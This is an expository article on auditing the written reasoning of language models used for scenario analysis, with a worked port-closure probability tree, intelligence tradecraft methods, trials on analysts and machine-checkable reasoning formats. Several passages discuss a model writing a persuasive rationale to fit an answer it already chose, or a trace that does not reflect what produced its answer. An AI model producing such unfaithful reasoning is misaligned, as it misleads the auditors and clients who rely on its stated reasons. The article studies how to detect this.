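# Auditing the reasoning of language models used for scenario analysis

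## Scenario analysis, reasoning trees and what an audit examines

Scenario analysis is the practice of working out several ways a situation could develop, what each depends on and, sometimes, how likely each is. Governments use it to test policies, companies to test strategies, and intelligence and defence staffs to prepare for possible crises. Analysts have begun to give part of this work to language models, which can now write pages of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning appears to explain the model's conclusion. An auditor examines it, along with anything else the system recorded, to decide how far to rely on that conclusion.

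Scenario analysis is much older than language models. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, trace its prominence to the oil company Shell, whose planning group wrote a family of scenarios in the early 1970s. These ranged from producer states restricting the oil supply to continued growth without a crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through the disruption scenario, which was useful whether or not anyone there had predicted the embargo.

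### Exploring futures and estimating probabilities

Planners in this tradition call a story "plausible" if it can happen, whether or not it is likely, and they treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible. They also want each story to be internally consistent, to bear on the decision at hand and to challenge what the organisation expects. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK Government Office for Science, describes a common method. Participants pick two drivers of change that are both important and highly uncertain, draw each as an axis between opposite outcomes, and describe life in each of the four quadrants. The handbook recommends looking at least five years ahead, more often 10 to 20, and warns that scenarios are not predictions.

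Estimating a probability differs from generating scenarios because it means answering a dated question with a number that someone can later score. Polyscene, the scenario-generating software that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, illustrates the difference. Starting from conditions on 1 January 2021 and allowing at most five events per story, it produced three outcomes for the Suez Canal, such as a closed route, diverted shipping lines, or both. Two of these later happened: a blockage shut the canal in March 2021, and container lines began avoiding the Red Sea in December 2023. None of the three included the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The software doesn't rank stories by likelihood, so a shipping manager can learn from its output that a closure deserves a plan, but not how much to spend on one.

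In practice people blur the two. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) instructs a model to imagine scenarios in which an event does or does not occur, then give a probability between 0% and 100%. The scenarios appear to justify the probability, but the prompt doesn't require the model to base the probability on them.

Suppose a company asks a model whether the port it ships through will close for more than 30 days this year. An exploratory answer might cross labour relations with weather and describe a quiet year, a strike, a storm, and a strike and a storm together. An estimate needs a scenario tree, a diagram of successive events in which each branch is a possible outcome and may carry a probability. The model writes two branches:

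| Branch | First step | Second step | Third step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour dispute | Strike: 0.4 | Talks fail: 0.5 | No court order ends the strike: 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Storm | No strike: 0.6 | Storm damages the port: 0.05 | Repairs take over 30 days: 0.4 | 0.012 |

Each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so 0.5 is the chance that talks fail given that a strike has begun. This is why the probabilities multiply along a branch. The results for the two branches add, because one branch begins with a strike and the other without, and they cannot both happen in the same year. The total is 0.132, or about 13%. The model's conclusion, however, puts the chance of a long closure at "about 25%", nearly double that total, with no explanation for the gap.

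The tree also relies on a hidden assumption, a claim that the conclusion needs but the written reasoning never states. The labour branch stops at "no court order" and counts everything past that point as a closure of more than 30 days, so the total depends on every such strike lasting that long. This is a key assumption, meaning one whose failure would change the conclusion. If only half of those strikes ran past 30 days, the branch would fall to 0.06 and the total to 0.072. The tree leaves out the year with both a strike and a storm, which the four-quadrant exercise would have revealed. With the tree's own storm figures, a storm in a year when the strike does not itself cause a long closure adds only 0.0056, so an auditor can note the omission without pursuing it further.

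### Who uses models for this

*AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, conducted by the Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Two-thirds of the experts already used AI in their work. Of those, 69% said they used it for trend analysis or clustering, 63% for scenario development and 60% for horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. In the private sector, 93% of respondents believed they had the relevant skills, compared with 53% in the public sector. The respondents came from the networks of the Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation, so the figures, now well over a year old, describe people who already do foresight for a living.

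Output quality was the most common reservation in the survey, at 30% of mentions, followed by transparency and verification at 12%. The World Economic Forum reports that because the sources and logic behind an output are hidden, checking it takes so much human effort that the work becomes "an audit rather than an exercise". Many of the practitioners surveyed are already auditing models' reasoning, mostly without a method.

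Intelligence agencies have gone further than the survey suggests. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes his promise that the technology "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which seems at odds with producing a report that no human wrote.

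Businesses are drawn to AI scenario analysis by its speed. George Shinkle of UNSW Business School, interviewed in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, says a two-day offsite can now begin with a 20-minute conversation that yields a dozen plausible futures. One mid-sized manufacturer used AI to turn bland supply-chain stories into a scenario about a year-long geopolitical blockade, and its executives then invested in local sourcing. *A faster way to build scenarios that yield strategic insight* (2025), in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, recommends a streamlined process that uses generative AI and exposes managers' unexamined assumptions. The model's own assumptions also need to be exposed.

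### The records an auditor may receive

Ideally, the auditor gets the whole audit trail: prompts, sources, reasoning, dialogue, tool calls, software versions and the final answer. More often, the auditor gets only part of it. It helps to know who structured that part, because a tree that software built during the analysis is a different kind of evidence from one that somebody drew afterwards.

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrapped a model in a program that builds a search tree. The program prompts the model for several candidate next steps, has it rate each resulting position and keeps the best few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the method in the same terms: the root is the problem, a node is a partial line of reasoning, an edge is one step and a leaf is a complete solution. The best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player must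 combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 rated positions as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept five at each step. It solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single chain of steps.

If the program logs everything, an auditor can see which candidates the model proposed, how it rated them and which branches the program pruned. The log doesn't show what would have followed from a pruned branch, or any possibilities the model never proposed. It may also record a rating without the reasons for it. Yao and colleagues accept rough ratings because a search needs only approximate guidance. That is reasonable for a puzzle where any one solution will do. In scenario analysis, the unlikely branch may be the one the client is paying to hear about, and a program that prunes the storm branch also removes its 0.012 from the total. A search tree also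 differs from a scenario tree. Its branches are alternative steps in reasoning, and "maybe" rates how promising a line of reasoning is rather than how probable a strike is.

Newer models do much of this searching inside a single continuous text, the reasoning trace or chain of thought, which often contains backtracking. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's reasoning, and defines backtracking for it as the point where a trace explicitly revises or abandons a stated hypothesis, because of new evidence or a logical mismatch, and changes direction. In the port case, the trace might first give the strike a probability of 0.6, then cite the year remaining on the dockworkers' contract and lower the figure to 0.4. A tidy tree would omit the abandoned figure and the fact that the whole estimate depends on one contract, but the trace preserves both.

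A trace contains only what the model wrote down. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often leaves out elementary steps. In one chemistry check, it added 48, 18 and 36 valence electrons to get 102 without first stating how many each kind of atom contributes, while two other models included that step. Any chemist can restore it, but a missing premise about how long dock strikes last is harder to restore because the reader may not notice that it is missing.

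Some systems produce a dialogue between several model-driven agents with different roles. For example, one argues that a strike will happen, another attacks the argument, and a third writes the conclusion. The transcript shows who raised each objection and whether anyone answered it. It usually omits the reasoning each agent did before posting a message, and it may omit the instructions that set the roles. Without those instructions, an auditor cannot tell whether an agent objected on its own judgment or because it was told to. Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence when they all run on the same model.

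The simplest dialogue has one person and one chatbot. In the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, two staff members set out the seven prompts they used to build scenarios for strategy meetings. They began with a description of their organisation and its surroundings, then moved to lists of possible disruptions, which they had the chatbot combine into four stories and a summary table. They advise correcting the chatbot after every reply. A saved copy of such a session would show which ideas came from the staff and which from the chatbot, but not why the chatbot listed those disruptions rather than others.

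Auditors can also impose a structure on a trace after the fact by arranging its steps into a reasoning tree, which shows which steps support, oppose or replace others. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated a version of this in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*. A second model condenses the trace into a sketch of its main steps, and the tool cuts the trace at cue words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The second model then matches each piece to a step in the sketch and labels the piece as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying, and the tool assembles the tree. *ReJump* (2025) similarly treats a trace as a walk over a tree. *Playing Psychic* (2026) uses features such as depth, branching and explicit backtracking to predict whether a model's answers to coding tasks are correct.

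Jiang and colleagues tested how well the shape of a reasoning tree predicts whether an answer is right. They collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from five models on mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, and trained a classifier to tell them apart from the trees alone. It was right 71% to 77% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 67% to 72% for a classifier given only the length of the trace and 50% for guessing. Shape therefore carries some information, but length alone provides most of it. All the questions had known answers, so the results do not show that a well-shaped analysis of a port strike is more likely to be right.

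The reconstructed tree also omits most of the wording, and its links are the auditor's interpretation. A careless reconstruction can make a flawed argument look sound. For example, if an auditor draws arrows from both port branches to "about 25%", the diagram shows two supports for the conclusion and hides the addition error.

Luo and colleagues note that companies with closed models typically hide the raw trace and provide only answers, summaries or coarse controls over reasoning. A provider's summary of the port analysis might read, "Considered labour and weather risks and estimated the chance of a long closure at about 25%." This is accurate, but the reader can't discover from it that the branches add up to 13%.

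### Three questions about one answer

For any record of a model's reasoning, an auditor can ask whether the argument is sound, whether it is the reason the model reached its answer, and whether the conclusion is true. People often confuse these questions, usually by treating a well-argued record as proof that the answer to all three is yes.

For an auditor, an argument is sound when the available evidence gives each premise decent support and the conclusion follows from the premises. Logicians require the premises to be true, but nobody knows the true probability of the strike. Even if its premises are well supported, the port argument is unsound because they imply a probability of 13.2%, not 25%. An auditor can check this with a calculator, without access to the model.

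Whether the argument produced the answer is a question about faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. Here the record fits several explanations. The model may have taken 25% from an insurer's note among its sources and written the tree alongside it. It may have used the tree and added an unstated allowance for causes it had not listed. Or it may have misread 0.012 as 0.12, which would make the branches add up to 0.24, or about 25%. The text would be identical in all three cases. A counterfactual rerun, which repeats the analysis with one input changed, can help to separate them. Halving the chance of a strike to 0.2 lowers the tree's total to 0.076, so an answer that stayed at 25% would suggest that the tree had little influence on it.

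Whether the port closes or stays open, the outcome cannot show that a probability of 25% was wrong. A forecaster can instead show a record over many questions in which about a quarter of the events given 25% happened. The 25% figure may even be the better one, although it is badly argued, because the tree omits causes such as a cyberattack or a blocked channel. If those causes together added about 12 percentage points, 25% would be close to correct.

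The answers to the three questions can therefore come apart in almost any combination, as four versions of the port case show:

| What happened | Sound argument? | Reason for the answer? | Conclusion right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies 25% from an insurer's note; causes missing from the tree make that figure about right | No | No | Yes |
| The model slips a decimal place and reports 25%; the tree's 13% was about right | No | Yes | No |
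| The model copies an accurate 13% from a report and writes a tree to match | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model computes 13% from well-supported inputs; the union has already settled in private | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is the uncomfortable case for auditors, because they could not have detected the problem from the record. The case in the third row would also pass an inspection of the text, and it would not harm the client until the copied report was wrong.

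Researchers and practitioners disagree about which of these questions an audit should prioritize. Some think auditors should read the text as an argument, because its gaps and errors are worth finding whether or not the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Others think models should be required to write their reasoning in a form that software can check, so that a program would reject a "25%" whose branches add up to 0.132. A third group would judge a model by how it behaves when its inputs change and how often its past forecasts came true, and would treat the written reasoning as secondary evidence at best.

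## The view that written reasoning should be audited as an argument

Some auditors assess a model's reasoning as they would any other argument, without considering how the model came to write it. In the port case, this is enough to find the main fault, which is the gap between the tree's 13% and the model's 25%. That gap would be the same if a junior analyst had written the tree.

### Why the author need not matter

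Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends on what the sentences mean, so anyone who understands them can check. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, argues that intelligence analysis has a logical form that "does not depend on the human brain". He was criticizing training that focuses on analysts' psychology, but if he is right, his point also applies to software.

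Readers of intelligence reports have always had to audit the reasoning as an argument, because they cannot see into an analyst's head. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* describes an army battalion commander who disagrees about where the enemy will attack and asks the intelligence officer, "How did you arrive at your analytic conclusion?" A well-trained officer can set out the conclusion, the evidence, the logic connecting them, the assumptions and the gaps in the information. Taken literally, the question is about the officer's thought process, but an argument is more useful because the commander can challenge it.

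An account of the thinking behind a conclusion might be wrong in any case. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book on the psychology of analysis, the former CIA officer Richards Heuer observes that analysts who lay out their evidence systematically often find that very few factors drive their judgment, though they had thought a large mass of information did. They would sincerely have given the wrong reasons if asked beforehand, yet agencies still review such people's reports. So it seems odd to require a model to report its reasons accurately before anyone reads its argument. But Heuer was writing about people, and his remark gives no reason to think that models misreport their reasons in the same ways or as rarely.

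The case is weaker for premises that nobody can check. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has analysts judge a piece of information separately from its source, because an excellent source can pass on third-hand material of low quality. But it also has them check the source's access, motive and past record. An auditor can judge an inference without checking its source, but not a bare number. If the model writes "talks fail: 0.5" and cites nothing, the only reason to accept 0.5 is that the model wrote it. An auditor who wants to judge the argument alone has to trace each number back to something checkable, such as how past dock disputes ended, or mark it as unsupported.

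### The tradecraft behind the view

Sherman Kent, who brought a historian's methods to US intelligence, pictured an analysis as a pyramid, with facts as the wide base, sound assumptions as the sides, and the most likely future at the top. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), which reprints an introduction to Heuer's book, also describes the "linchpin analysis" of MacEachin, a later CIA manager. He wanted analysts to name the drivers of a situation and then state their linchpins, the assumptions about those drivers that held the argument together.

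This became official policy after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. A reform law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for analytic integrity, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (McMahon, 2024). The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information. They should explain what follows if it proves wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment. They should also assess plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information and keep the product internally consistent.

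An auditor can apply nearly all of this to a text without knowing who wrote it. The port analysis fails on consistency, and the failure would change the wording of an official report. ODNI uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20% and "unlikely" for 20% to 45%. The tree's probability falls in the first range, but the model's conclusion falls in the second.

#### Checking key assumptions

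*Key Assumptions Check* sets out a four-step routine for stating and testing assumptions. Analysts first write down their current line of analysis. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. Next, they challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the analysis needs and consider what information would undermine them.

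The Washington sniper case of 2002 shows why it helps to check an assumption part by part. The working assumption was that the sniper was a lone white man with military training, driving a white van. That is five claims, and they varied widely in strength. It was highly likely that the sniper was male. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice, driving a blue Chevrolet Caprice. This example has the benefit of hindsight. An analyst who ran the check in 2002 would have learned only that the description was weakly supported, but that would still have been worth knowing.

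#### Competing hypotheses

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses for a different failing. Most analysts, he thought, pick the likeliest answer by intuition, look for support, find some and stop. His procedure has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
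3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, asking how well that item fits every hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns, trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
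8. Name future events that would show the situation taking a different course.

The third step depends on what Heuer calls diagnosticity. Evidence that fits every hypothesis is useless for choosing among them, however much of it there is. For example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it usually ranks first. The finished grid serves as an audit trail.

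Niemoczynski objects to this on logical grounds. A hypothesis may have little against it only because nobody has found the contrary evidence, or because an adversary has hidden it. In his worked example, about whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons, counting the evidence against each hypothesis favours a natural tremor, with two items against it and three against each rival. His own method rates how well each hypothesis explains the evidence as a whole, and it favours a concealed test, by 20 points to 15 and 11. His warning about missing evidence is fair, but Heuer gives it too. Discussing India's 1998 tests, Heuer tells analysts tempted to write "there is no evidence" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any. An auditor should also catch a flaw in Niemoczynski's example. Two of the three hypotheses are "India is not testing" and "the tremor was natural", and the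 second is just one way for the first to be true.

#### Warrants

A grid relates evidence to hypotheses but has no place for the rule that links them, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. An argument map draws claims as boxes and support or opposition as arrows, and an auditor can write a warrant on each arrow. In the labour branch, the arrow runs from "no court order ends the strike" to "the port closes for more than 30 days". Its warrant is the tree's hidden assumption, "a dock strike that no court stops lasts more than 30 days". Writing this on the arrow makes it obvious that the assumption needs figures to support it.

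### Questioning the port tree

An analyst can combine these techniques into a procedure and apply it to a model's tree in about an hour. The first step is to list the tree's claims. The port tree contains six probabilities, the claim that the two branches cannot overlap, the unstated claim that they cover every cause worth counting, and the conclusion. None of the six probabilities has a source, which was easy to miss in the table layout.

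The analyst asks what must be true for each claim to hold. "No court order ends the strike: 0.6" means the courts have a 40% chance of stopping a strike once talks have failed, and this estimate depends on the law on such orders staying the same. If the legislature restricts these orders and the 0.6 becomes 0.9, the labour branch rises from 0.12 to 0.18 and the total from 0.132 to 0.192.

Then the analyst looks for missing branches. In its instructions for event trees, the Defense Intelligence Agency requires alternatives that do not overlap and that together cover the possibilities, and it warns of intelligence failures when an adversary takes an option nobody foresaw. The port tree omits storms in a strike year, but including them would add only 0.0056 to the probability of a long closure. That is the chance of a strike that does not itself close the port for long (0.4 minus 0.12, or 0.28),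 times 0.05 for storm damage and 0.4 for slow repairs. A cyberattack or a blocked channel could add far more, but the tree has no figures for calculating either.

The next job is to rate each assumption, both for how well supported it is and for how much depends on it. The ratings below are the kind an analyst might give, and each total changes one thing and leaves the rest of the tree alone:

| Assumption | Support | If it fails | New total |
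|---|---|---|---|
| The dockworkers' contract keeps the chance of a strike at 0.4 | Fair; the contract has a year to run | Chance of a strike returns to 0.6 | 0.188 |
| The law on court orders stays as it is | Good, unless a bill is pending | 0.6 becomes 0.9 | 0.192 |
| Every strike that no court stops lasts over 30 days | None given | Only half last that long | 0.072 |
| A storm in a strike year adds nothing | False, but minor | Add the missing branch | 0.138 |

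No single change raises the total to 25%. Even if courts could never stop a strike, the total would reach only 21.2%. But if the contract fails to restrain the union and the law also changes, the total is 27.8%, above the model's figure. Checking assumptions one at a time would miss this combination. The two failures might well occur together, since a union that can no longer be ordered back to work has more reason to strike.

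The analyst also asks what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and Heuer's idea of diagnosticity helps identify it. A union leader's threat to strike is weak evidence, because unions that mean to settle make threats too. In his example grid on whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing, Heuer gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements for much the same reason. A bill to restrict court orders would be stronger evidence, as would shipping lines quietly booking berths elsewhere. The analyst writes these signs down in advance so that they are harder to explain away later.

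The analyst goes back to the model only after that, and the wording of the question matters. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives examples of badly framed questions. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" assumes that Iraq has WMD, and "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" assumes that China will launch them. "Why did you overestimate the risk?" has the same fault, because it implies that the model should lower its estimate. A more neutral request would be "List each cause of a closure longer than 30 days, with its probability and your evidence, and show how they combine." For the court order, the analyst might ask which legal routes could end a dock strike this year and how often each has worked.

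The model's reply is new text that the analyst also has to audit. If the model now explains that its 25% included an allowance for cyberattacks, that may or may not be how it reached the figure the first time. Either way, the allowance is a new premise that accounts for about 12 percentage points, and it needs evidence. Models can also help list assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check* reports that Scott Roberts had GPT-4 run an assumptions check on a finished report, and that GPT-4 found about 30 assumptions of "varying quality".

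### What trials on human analysts found

Intelligence agencies adopted these techniques largely because they seemed sensible. Researchers have since tested them in trials and found little evidence that they lead to more correct answers.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the more careful trials, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half received half a day of training in the technique and were told to use it. All the analysts then got the same puzzle about a captive from one of four invented tribes. The tribes make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and twelve facts about the captive, such as his language, are more common in some tribes than in others. If the facts are treated as independent, combining them with the population shares by Bayes' theorem gives the most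 probable tribe a probability of 46%.

| What analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how sensitive their conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 with usable working |

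Training made the analysts far more likely to test their conclusions, which is much of what an auditor wants, but it did almost nothing to improve their accuracy. It also seems to have led them to neglect the population shares, on which Heuer's procedure gives no guidance. Anyone who audits the port tree should therefore ask how often comparable ports have closed for more than 30 days, because neither a grid nor a tree prompts that question.

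The last row is the most relevant to models. Nine of the 25 trained analysts filled in a grid and then gave a conclusion that did not match it. So people also make the port analysis's mistake of drawing a conclusion that doesn't match the working, and a reader can find this mistake by reading the text.

The accuracy result is only limited evidence against the technique. With nine right answers out of 25 in one group and eight out of 24 in the other, the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The "untrained" group was also told to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic items and explain why it had rejected the alternatives, which is a fair summary of Heuer's method, and 14 of its members drew a grid like his without being taught to. The puzzle supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence, so nobody could benefit from thinking of a possibility that others had missed.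 Dhami and colleagues argue that the technique would do still worse on messier, real problems, but that doesn't follow for the steps that the puzzle gave people no chance to use.

Other results are also unfavourable to the technique. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) studied the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate, according to the summary in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020). That paper also cites a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith in which the technique reduced neither confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

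One explanation, from Dhami and colleagues, who draw on Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock among others, is that the technique is vague about how to choose hypotheses and what counts as inconsistent evidence, so analysts apply it unevenly. In the trial, only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, add that going through evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing when two items depend on each other. They also cite a warning from Chang and Tetlock that correcting one bias can produce the opposite bias, for instance by turning overconfidence into underconfidence.

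In a 2016 review for the research organisation RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that no agency routinely measured whether the techniques worked. The few earlier trials had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of a pair of experiments but had little effect in the other. Studies of devil's advocates found that using one sometimes made people more confident in the view under attack.

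Artner and colleagues also read a sample of finished intelligence reports, much as an auditor would. Of 29 CIA assessments, 23 showed no sign of a structured technique. Those tended to project current trends forward and leave their assumptions unstated. One of the other six was built on an assumptions check. It listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, with the evidence for and against each and what would follow if each were wrong. Across the whole sample, reports that used structured techniques generally separated assumptions from judgments better and argued more logically. The reviewers also identified a National Intelligence Council memo that relied on a crucial assumption open to challenge. They worked from the text and did not check whether the better-argued reports proved more accurate. Analysts who choose to use a technique may also be more careful anyway.

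### The defenders' replies

Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, thinks that critics who ask about accuracy misunderstand the purpose of the techniques, which are "thinking tools" valuable because they make reasoning transparent and defensible and leave a record that others can review. Heuer had written that no procedure can guarantee a correct answer, but he did claim that his would improve the odds, and the trials don't support that claim. A more recent RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, proposes keeping the established techniques and adding forecasting methods to them, which seems a sensible response to the evidence on accuracy.

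The defence is stronger for auditing models than for training analysts. The trials tested whether a technique helps people form their own judgment, whereas an auditor uses it to find faults in an existing one. The closest evidence comes from a study that Dhami and colleagues describe in their 2019 paper. In that study, Murukannaiah and colleagues added prompts for underlying premises and critical questions to the competing-hypotheses grid. Among 20 students, those with the prompts stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned more repeatably. The sample was very small, however, and the students too were analysing a problem rather than auditing someone else's answer.

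No auditing technique can fully make up for a lack of subject knowledge. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that generic methods do not teach analysts how another political system works or what a report from inside it means. Similarly, an auditor who knows nothing about docks can find the addition error and the missing branch, but it takes a labour lawyer to know that judges in this country almost never halt a dock strike, and that 0.6 was therefore too low.

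### When the answer may have come first

The main objection is that a model may write a persuasive argument to fit an answer it had already chosen. In *Language Machines*, a review of Leif Weatherby's book of that name, Barnes (2026) argues that models provide "polished outputs with opaque origins" and so don't meet Kent's demand for reasoning that others can audit. Barnes, a retired CIA officer, would let analysts use them to generate hypotheses and challenge assumptions, but never for final estimates. Although Gustafson has faith in structured techniques, he also doubts that AI systems can yet lay out their reasoning clearly.

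A writer who starts with an estimate of 25% can choose premises that lead to it. Even if every premise is true and the arithmetic is correct, the argument can mislead because of what the writer left out. Heuer saw the same danger in people, who can easily make a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. A model can produce such a list in seconds, but only experiments can show how often models work backwards in this way.

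Proponents reply that courts, editors and intelligence reviewers have always had to assess arguments written to support a predetermined conclusion. A judge does not need to know whether a barrister believes the brief. The other side looks for what the brief omits, which is why the questioning procedure concentrates on missing branches, rival hypotheses and contrary evidence. Suppose the model copied an accurate 13% from a report and then wrote a tree to match. An auditor who independently confirms the inputs, and searches for omitted causes without finding any that matter, has good grounds for accepting 13%, even though the model did not derive it from the tree.

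That reply covers one answer, and only as far as the auditor can check the answer's premises. It gives the client no reason to trust the model's next tree without another audit. It also doesn't justify the 0.4 for the strike if the only support for that number is the model's assertion.

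## The view that reasoning must be written in a form software can check

Questioning the port tree by hand takes an analyst about an hour, much of it spent looking for things the model left out. Some researchers would rather change how the model writes, so that an omission shows up as a failed test. In ordinary prose, a model can skip a step and the text will still read smoothly. If the model has to name each step and record its inputs and outputs, a program can count the steps, check that each step's output matches the next step's input, and redo the sums.

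In a medical example from Leng, Cohen and colleagues' *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025), a model has to apply a list of scoring rules to a patient's notes. Its reasoning reads well, but the model uses the wrong measurement for the first rule, skips the second and never checks the units for the third. Because the final answer happens to be right, training that rewards only right answers would reinforce all three faults, and a reader who checked only the answer would miss them.

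### Traces with named steps

Leng and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to write what they call semi-structured reasoning. They first trained it on sample traces that Claude models had written in this format, then rewarded it for correct answers in the correct form. The traces look like the log of a Python program, in which each line gives a function's name, inputs and output. The model writes the outputs itself, without running any code, so a step can be a task that is hard to code, such as finding a patient's temperature in a page of notes.

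The port analysis might look like this in a simplified version of the format:

```
list_causes("port closed over 30 days")  ->  ["labour dispute", "storm"]
estimate_branch("labour dispute")        ->  0.12
estimate_branch("storm")                 ->  0.012
add_branches([0.12, 0.012])              ->  0.25
```

A structured audit is a short test that somebody writes by hand and runs on every such record. One test might require as many "estimate_branch" lines as there are causes on the list. This trace passes, but it would have failed if the model had left out the estimate for the storm. Another test might redo the addition, and this trace fails it. Writing these tests requires no knowledge of ports, but they can't detect that cyberattacks are missing from the list.

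The format did not make the model less accurate. On medical calculations that follow a list of rules, it got 43% right, compared with 38% for a model with comparable training that reasoned in ordinary prose. On calculations that follow a formula, it got 84% right, compared with 76%. Averaged over all ten benchmarks, the two models were about equally accurate.

The audits themselves gave very uneven results:

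| Task | What the audit tests | Traces failing | Right when failing | Right when passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Rule scores added up correctly | 20% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly correct | 49% | 84% | 83% |

A model that skips a rule leaves out part of the calculation, so it makes sense that accuracy more than halves. Long lists of rules may also be harder in other ways, which could account for some of the gap. The arithmetic audit on the formula tasks flagged nearly half of all traces, but their answers were as accurate as the rest. This is probably because the marking scheme accepts any number within a set tolerance of the target, while the audit requires an exact match, so a model that rounds too early fails the audit but still gets the mark.

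Both audits sound reasonable, and only by comparing failures with known answers could Leng and colleagues tell that one was worth running and the other was nearly useless. Someone auditing scenario analyses has few known answers, and may spend weeks investigating rounding errors.

A pass also gives hardly any reason to trust a trace, although a failure is a good reason to distrust it. The model got 43% of the rule-based questions right overall, and 47% of those where it evaluated every rule.

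Hand-written audits need someone who knows the task. Leng and colleagues also tried an automatic alternative, the typicality audit, which flags unusual sequences of steps. They reduced each trace to an ordered list of step names, such as "extract data, convert units, evaluate rule", and fitted simple statistical models that give each sequence a probability. On the formula tasks, accuracy was 72% in the third of traces that were least typical under one of these models and 97% in the most typical third. On the rule tasks, the figures were 32% and 57%.

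An unusual trace can still be right, however. When Leng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write in the same format, its most typical traces on the rule tasks were right less often than its least typical ones, though the difference could be chance. If a model usually makes the same mistake, its typical traces will contain that mistake. Typicality looks like a poor guide for scenario analysis in any case, because an unusual trace may be the one that contains a new idea.

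### Translating steps into logic

A structured audit mostly looks at the shape of a trace. To test whether one sentence follows from another, a program needs the sentences in a logical notation. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use a language model to translate each step, then pass the result to a solver, a program that can prove whether a set of formulas implies another formula or contradicts it. For each step, their system works as follows:

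1. The model translates the step into a formula. If it fails after several attempts, the system marks the step untranslatable.
2. The solver tests the formula against everything accepted so far. If the formula contradicts it, the system records an error. If the formula already follows, the system accepts the step.
3. Otherwise, the model looks for a premise that would make the step follow, either in the source documents or in common sense.
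4. The solver tests whether the premise is consistent with what came before and whether the step now follows. If not, the system marks the step ungrounded.

One example is the question of whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the reasoning trace reads, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This follows from the birth year only if the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Nobody would dispute that premise, but the trace never stated it.

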